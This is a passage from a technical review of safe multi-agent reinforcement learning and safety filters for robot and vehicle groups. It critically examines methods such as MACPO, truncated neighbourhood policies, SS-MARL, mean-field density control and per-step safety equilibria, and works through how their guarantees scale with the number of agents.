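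Filters that need no messages differ in what they assume about other agents. The shields for a line of cars work even if the car ahead does not cooperate, whereas graph barrier functions require every agent to follow the same policy. In *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025) let each agent either prepare for the worst the others might do or stay close to a safe policy known in advance. Switching between these strategies ensures that a permitted input exists.

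A platoon could coordinate through messages and switch to a shield when the messages stop, but the shield protects only cars that already keep the gap it requires. In the earlier example, that gap was 30 m at 20 m/s. Cars driving 10 m apart would first have to open another 20 m using their last agreed plan, and at a speed difference of 2 m/s this would take about ten seconds. The plans in the tests by Ohnemus and colleagues covered only one and four seconds.

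## Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning with local or average information

Constrained reinforcement learning builds the safety requirement into training, so that the agents learn policies whose costs stay within a budget, whereas run-time filters correct actions that a policy has already proposed. It needs no model of the dynamics and no joint optimisation while the agents move. But every agent's reward and cost depend on what all N agents do. In *Scaling up multi-agent reinforcement learning for large agent teams and long-horizon tasks*, Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2026) list the number of agents among the critical considerations for applying multi-agent learning to complex problems. Researchers therefore try to have each agent learn only from its nearest neighbours or from the average behaviour of the population.

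### Constrained policy optimisation

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, developed MACPO, against which most later methods compare themselves. All agents share one reward R, and agent i also has a cost $C_i$ and a budget $d_i$. The agents look for a joint policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_i(s_t,a_{i,t})\Big] \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

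where γ is the discount factor. This is the average-cost guarantee, the weakest of the three kinds, and it applies to each agent separately. With a budget of 0.1 each, 100 agents may together have an expected cost of 10.

The agents improve their policies in small steps. The difficulty is that agent i's cost can rise although its own policy has not changed, because the others' new policies lead it into different situations. Gu and colleagues bound this effect. If the joint policy changes from π to $\bar\pi$, then

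$$J_i(\bar\pi) \le J_i(\pi) + L_i(\bar\pi_i) + \nu_i \sum_{j=1}^{N} D(\pi_j,\bar\pi_j), \qquad \nu_i = \frac{4\gamma \max|A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$L_i$ estimates how agent i's new policy changes its cost, assuming the agents still visit the same states as before. D is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence across all states, where the divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The advantage function $A_i$ compares the expected cost of taking a particular action with the expected cost of following the policy.

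The agents update one after another in random order. Each maximises the shared reward, given the new policies of the agents before it, and keeps its own change small enough that no agent's bound exceeds the budget. Gu and colleagues prove that the reward then never falls from one round to the next and that the policies satisfy every budget throughout.

This proof permits only tiny steps, which shrink as the number of agents grows. Suppose γ = 0.99, the advantages never exceed 1, and agent i is 0.1 below its budget. With $L_i$ at zero, the D's may sum to at most 2.5 millionths. If each policy draws an acceleration from a normal distribution of fixed width, a single agent could shift its mean by 0.22% of a standard deviation per round. If 100 agents split this total equally, each may shift its mean by only 0.022% per round, so moving it by one standard deviation takes about 4,500 rounds.

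The theorem also assumes exact advantage functions for every state and joint action, and a starting policy that already satisfies all budgets. The implementation has no such starting policy, and it estimates the advantages from samples with neural networks. It limits the average divergence over sampled states instead of the largest one, and leaves out the sum over the other agents. Each agent has the same fixed limit on its change regardless of the number of agents, N, so the omitted term can grow in proportion to N. When an update seems to break a budget, a recovery step lowers the cost and ignores the reward.

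MACPO uses the common approach of centralised training and decentralised execution. Gu and colleagues tested it on simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents, such as a four-legged "ant" divided among four agents. A robot incurs a cost of 1 if it comes within 1.8 m of a wall or topples over. They also tested a simpler variant, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which subtracts the cost from the reward using an adjustable weight. Both methods started with unsafe policies and reduced the costs to zero or nearly zero. HAPPO, a method without constraints, earned at least as much reward in every task. These results suggest that the approximations work on a few closely coupled agents, but the proof does not cover them because it requires a safe initial policy.

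### When distant agents matter less

Exact values for the whole group are out of reach once N is large. They may be unnecessary if distant agents hardly matter. Draw a graph that links agents which affect each other directly, and let agent i's κ-hop neighbourhood contain everyone at most κ links away. Spatial correlation decay is the property that influence falls geometrically with this distance. In one common form, it says that

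$$\big|Q_i(s_{\text{near}}, s_{\text{far}}) - Q_i(s_{\text{near}}, s'_{\text{far}})\big| \le c\,\varphi^{\kappa}, \qquad 0 < \varphi < 1,$$

where $Q_i$ is agent i's expected future reward or cost, $s_{\text{near}}$ describes its κ-hop neighbourhood, and $s_{\text{far}}$ and $s'_{\text{far}}$ are any two situations of everyone else. Agent i can then ignore the distant agents and make an error of at most $c\varphi^\kappa$, whatever the size of the network.

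On a square grid with one agent at each point, a κ-hop neighbourhood contains 2κ(κ + 1) + 1 agents.

| κ | Agents included | Influence left, φ = 0.8 | Influence left, φ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 64% | 90% |
| 5 | 61 | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 221 | 11% | 60% |
| 20 | 841 | 1.2% | 36% |
| 44 | 3,961 | 0.005% | 10% |

With φ = 0.8, 11% of the influence remains at a distance of ten links, and a neighbourhood of that size includes 221 agents. With φ = 0.95, 60% remains at that distance, and reducing it to about a tenth requires a neighbourhood of nearly 4,000 agents. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) notes that larger neighbourhoods also require more communication and make the value estimates less efficient, so κ has to be a compromise.

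The bound must cover all distant agents at once. On a network with 4k agents at distance k, if each of them had an influence of $0.8^k$ and these influences added up, the agents more than ten links away would together have 26 times the influence that agent i has on itself. The total influence of agents more than κ links away would fall below 0.1 only at κ = 40, with 3,281 agents in the neighbourhood.

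Part of the decay in influence with distance comes from discounting. If influence travels one link per time step, an agent k links away cannot affect agent i's costs during the first k steps, so it can change at most a fraction $\gamma^k$ of the largest possible discounted total. For γ = 0.99, this fraction is still 90% at ten links, and reducing it to 11% requires a neighborhood that extends 222 links and includes about 99,000 agents. If a late collision counts as much as an early one, discounting provides no decay. The rest of the decay has to come from the physical system. Radio signals weaken quickly with distance, but in a line of cars that amplifies braking, the effect of the first car grows along the line.

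*Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) applied truncation to constrained learning. It assumes that agents affect each other's dynamics less as the distance between them grows, and it restricts each agent to a κ-hop policy, which depends only on the states in that agent's κ-hop neighbourhood. If the original policies also depend less on more distant agents, replacing them with κ-hop policies changes the combined measure of reward and constraint violation by an amount of order $\varphi^\kappa$.

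Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) combined truncation with the sequential updates of MACPO in *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. By bounding the error of truncated advantage functions, they prove that agents which update κ-hop policies in turn can improve the joint reward and meet the safety constraints. Their practical algorithm, Scal-MAPPO-L, replaces the exact procedure with a penalty on the safety cost. They report that training with local interactions still improved rewards and satisfied the constraints on a set of benchmark tasks.

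A truncation error that is small as a percentage can still be large compared with a safety budget. With γ = 0.99 and a cost between 0 and 1 per step, the discounted total lies between 0 and 100. If the constant c equals this full range, an influence of 11% means that the estimated cost could be wrong by 11, which makes a budget of 1 meaningless. Even with φ = 0.8, reducing the error to below 0.1 takes 31 links and 1,985 agents. A designer could then tighten the budget from 1 to 0.9 and be sure of meeting the original one, if everything else in the calculation is exact.

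A neighbourhood of 221 agents with only two possible states each has about 3 × 10⁶⁶ joint states, so the agents cannot compute their values exactly and must approximate them with neural networks here too. Adding distant agents to the network does not change agent i's neighbourhood or its error bound, which is an advantage over methods that need the joint state of all agents. The group's total expected cost can still grow in proportion to N, because the budget applies to each agent separately.

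### SS-MARL with up to 96 agents

*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) tests how well a policy that uses local information works in larger groups. In its method, SS-MARL, a graph neural network combines what an agent senses with messages from the agents in radio range. Several rounds of messages bring in information from further away. Like the GCBF+ network, the network accepts any number of neighbours, so a policy trained with three agents can run on 96.

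The agents had to reach their goals without colliding with one another or with obstacles. Each had a budget of one collision per 100-step episode. Du and colleagues trained and tested every method with three, six and nine agents, and averaged the results over 100 test runs. A run counted as a success if all agents reached their goals, even if they collided on the way.

| Method | 3 agents: success, cost | 6 agents: success, cost | 9 agents: success, cost |
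|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL | 100%, 2.1 | 93%, 4.1 | 3%, 7.0 |
| InforMARL | 98%, 3.9 | 52%, 11.7 | 0%, 14.0 |
| MACPO with memory | 87%, 7.7 | 0%, 23.5 | 0%, 38.2 |

Du and colleagues state that SS-MARL met its constraint with nine agents. This makes sense only if the costs are team totals, which would make the budgets 3, 6 and 9. On that reading, MACPO's cost was about 2.6 times its budget with three agents and more than four times its budget with nine, despite its theorem and its access to global information. InforMARL has no budget.

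The scaling test used the policy trained with three agents, doubled the episode length to 200 steps, and added agents without further training. With 96 agents, more than 90% of runs succeeded and each agent had fewer than five collisions on average. By contrast, a policy trained with nine agents almost always failed. The longer episodes probably explain part of the difference, since the floor grows with the group and the goals are further away. Training nine agents together is also harder than training three.

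The floor area in these tests grows in proportion to the number of agents. If the side length follows the formula that Du and colleagues give for their smaller tests, an agent has on average about 0.4 others within its sensing radius in a group of three and about 0.6 in a group of 96. The experiment therefore shows that the policy works with more agents on larger floors, but it provides little evidence about how the policy handles crowding.

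Fewer than five collisions per agent is also a weak safety result. The budget of one per 100 steps would allow two in 200 steps, so the published limit is 2.5 times the budget. With 96 agents, it permits almost 480 counted collisions per run, or almost 240 separate events if each one counts for both agents. In a smaller test with two agents and two obstacles, the average cost during training settled around the budget, as expected when shorter and riskier routes earn more reward. Du and colleagues write that a budget of 1 could not tolerate a single collision, but a limit of 1 on the expected number allows one in every episode.

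Their theorem follows that of Gu and colleagues and makes the same assumptions. It also assumes that the agents update their policies one at a time, but in the best-performing version all agents share one network, so any update changes every policy at once. No collisions occurred in two hardware demonstrations, one with three miniature vehicles and one with six.

### Replacing the agents by their distribution

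When thousands of identical robots share a floor, a designer may care less about where a particular robot is than about how many are in each part of the floor. The mean-field approximation replaces the individual agents with their distribution μ, the fraction of agents in each state. Each agent then reacts to its own state and to μ, so the problem is the same size for a thousand agents as for a million.

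di Bernardo (2026), in *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations*, reviews a version in continuous space. For agents on a ring with density ρ(x,t), the density obeys

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[\rho\,(f*\rho + U)\big] = 0,$$

which says that agents move around but do not appear or vanish. The term f∗ρ is the velocity that results from interactions with all the others, and U is the velocity that the controller adds at each place. The designer chooses U so that the density approaches a target, and each robot applies the value of U at its own position. Experiments combined a few real robots with a larger number of virtual ones, up to 100 in total, and the density converged reliably to the targets. Each robot can also estimate the density from messages with its neighbours, which removes the need for a central computer.

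A real group of N agents never matches μ exactly. For a finite number X of states, a short calculation bounds the difference, under these assumptions:

- All agents follow the same policy and have the same dynamics.
- The others affect an agent only through the distribution.
- Given the current distribution, the agents' random movements are independent.
- If two distributions differ by e, the distributions expected one step later differ by at most Le.

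Measure the difference between two distributions by adding up the absolute differences over all states, so that it never exceeds 2. In one step, the fraction of agents in a state typically deviates from its expected value by about the square root of that value divided by N. Adding this up over X states gives an expected deviation of at most $\sqrt{X/N}$. If the group starts with distribution μ, the expected difference after H steps is therefore at most

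$$e_H \le \sqrt{\frac{X}{N}}\,\big(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}\big).$$

For 100 states, 20 steps and L = 1, the bound is 0.2 for a million agents but 2 for 10,000, which is too large to rule anything out. If L is 0.5, differences fade quickly and the bound for 10,000 agents drops to 0.2. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, much as disturbances grow along an unstable line of cars.

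Unlike most quantities in multi-agent safety, this error shrinks as the number of agents grows. If each agent in a forbidden state incurs a cost of 1, the average cost per agent differs from the mean-field prediction by at most $e_H$ in expectation. But the bound on the error in the total cost is N times as large, so it grows as √N. The total cost itself usually grows faster, in proportion to N if the policy keeps a fixed share of the agents in forbidden states.

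### Density limits and collisions

A limit on density does not stop two particular robots from colliding. If each 2 m by 2 m square may contain at most one robot per square metre, four robots can share a square, and two of them can touch. Smaller squares do not prevent this, because robots in adjacent squares can touch across the border. Once a square is too small to hold more than one robot, the density also no longer averages over many agents, so the approximation is no longer justified.

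Robots can be too close together even when their density exactly matches a uniform target. If N robots must stay 0.5 m apart on a floor with 10 m² per robot, and their positions are independent and uniformly distributed, the expected number of pairs that are too close is about 0.039(N − 1), ignoring the edges of the floor. This gives about four pairs for 100 robots and 39 for 1,000.

Density constraints are better suited to keeping a swarm out of a region. Di Bernardo describes barrier functions defined on the density, with a filter that changes the velocity field U as little as possible and whose size does not depend on N. His group was still developing them in 2026. He includes spacing between agents among the requirements motivating this work, but a constraint on the average cannot enforce spacing by itself. A designer could use the density to route the swarm and give each robot a local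 filter to prevent collisions. The guarantee against collisions would then come from the local filter and be subject to the limits of such filters in crowded neighbourhoods.

### Safety at every step

Cost budgets and density limits can both allow individual collisions. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* describes constraints that must hold at every time step as hard to learn and often left to an external filter. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) includes such constraints in the learning itself.

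Their agents learn two joint policies. One of them, $\pi_h$, aims only at safety. For a constraint h(x) ≥ 0, its value is

$$V_h(x) = \min_{t \ge 0}\ \gamma_h^{\,t+1} h(x_t),$$

which is the smallest future safety margin, as in DGPPO, but discounted. Discounting changes the size of h but not its sign, so if $V_h(x)$ is non-negative, the agents stay safe forever by following $\pi_h$. In this setting a late collision still counts as a violation, whereas in a discounted cost budget it almost disappears.

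To improve $\pi_h$, each agent in turn chooses its safest action while the others' actions stay fixed. For ten robots with five actions each, this takes 50 evaluations per joint state instead of 9,765,625. Li and Azizan prove that $V_h$ never decreases during this process and that the process converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can make the group safer by changing only its own policy.

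This equilibrium is conservative and may miss safe states. In the earlier example of three robots at a junction with room for one, the procedure can get stuck with all three about to enter and classify the state as unsafe, although the robots would be safe if two of them waited. It may miss more safe states in groups where many agents need to change their behaviour together.

The task policy then maximises the reward, again one agent at a time. Given the others' current actions, an agent may choose only actions after which $V_h$ stays non-negative, so the group could switch to $\pi_h$ at the next step and remain safe. Such an action always exists inside the safe region, because the agent's previous choice is still allowed after the others' updates. The result is a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise the reward by changing only its own policy within the actions allowed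 given the others' policies.

This is a much stronger guarantee than a cost budget, since it covers every agent at every step, and it does not weaken as N grows. But the proof requires deterministic dynamics and exact computation at every joint state, which soon becomes impossible as agents are added. Ten robots on 100 cells need about 5 × 10²¹ evaluations per round, even when they take turns. Each policy also depends on the joint state, which an agent with local sensors cannot observe.

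For larger systems, Li and Azizan's MADAC algorithm approximates the procedure with neural networks. The networks cannot list the permitted actions, so each agent has a penalty for unsafe actions instead. The theory requires safety in every state, but the penalty is adjusted using the average of the learned safety value over sampled states. It rises when the average is negative and falls when it is positive. With 99 states at +0.1 and one at −5, the average is about +0.05, so the penalty falls although one state is clearly unsafe.

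Li and Azizan tested MADAC on three simulated robots, each divided into two to four agents, that had to keep their balance and stay below speed limits. MADAC earned much higher rewards than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with equal or fewer violations. On the "ant" robot, it came close to the reward of HASAC, an unconstrained method, and violated the constraints far less often. MACPO failed to learn a policy without violations even on the simplest robot, although it used settings tuned by its developers. The results support the claim that safety at every step need not reduce reward much. They provide no evidence about fleets, because each test had at most four agents, all parts of one body.
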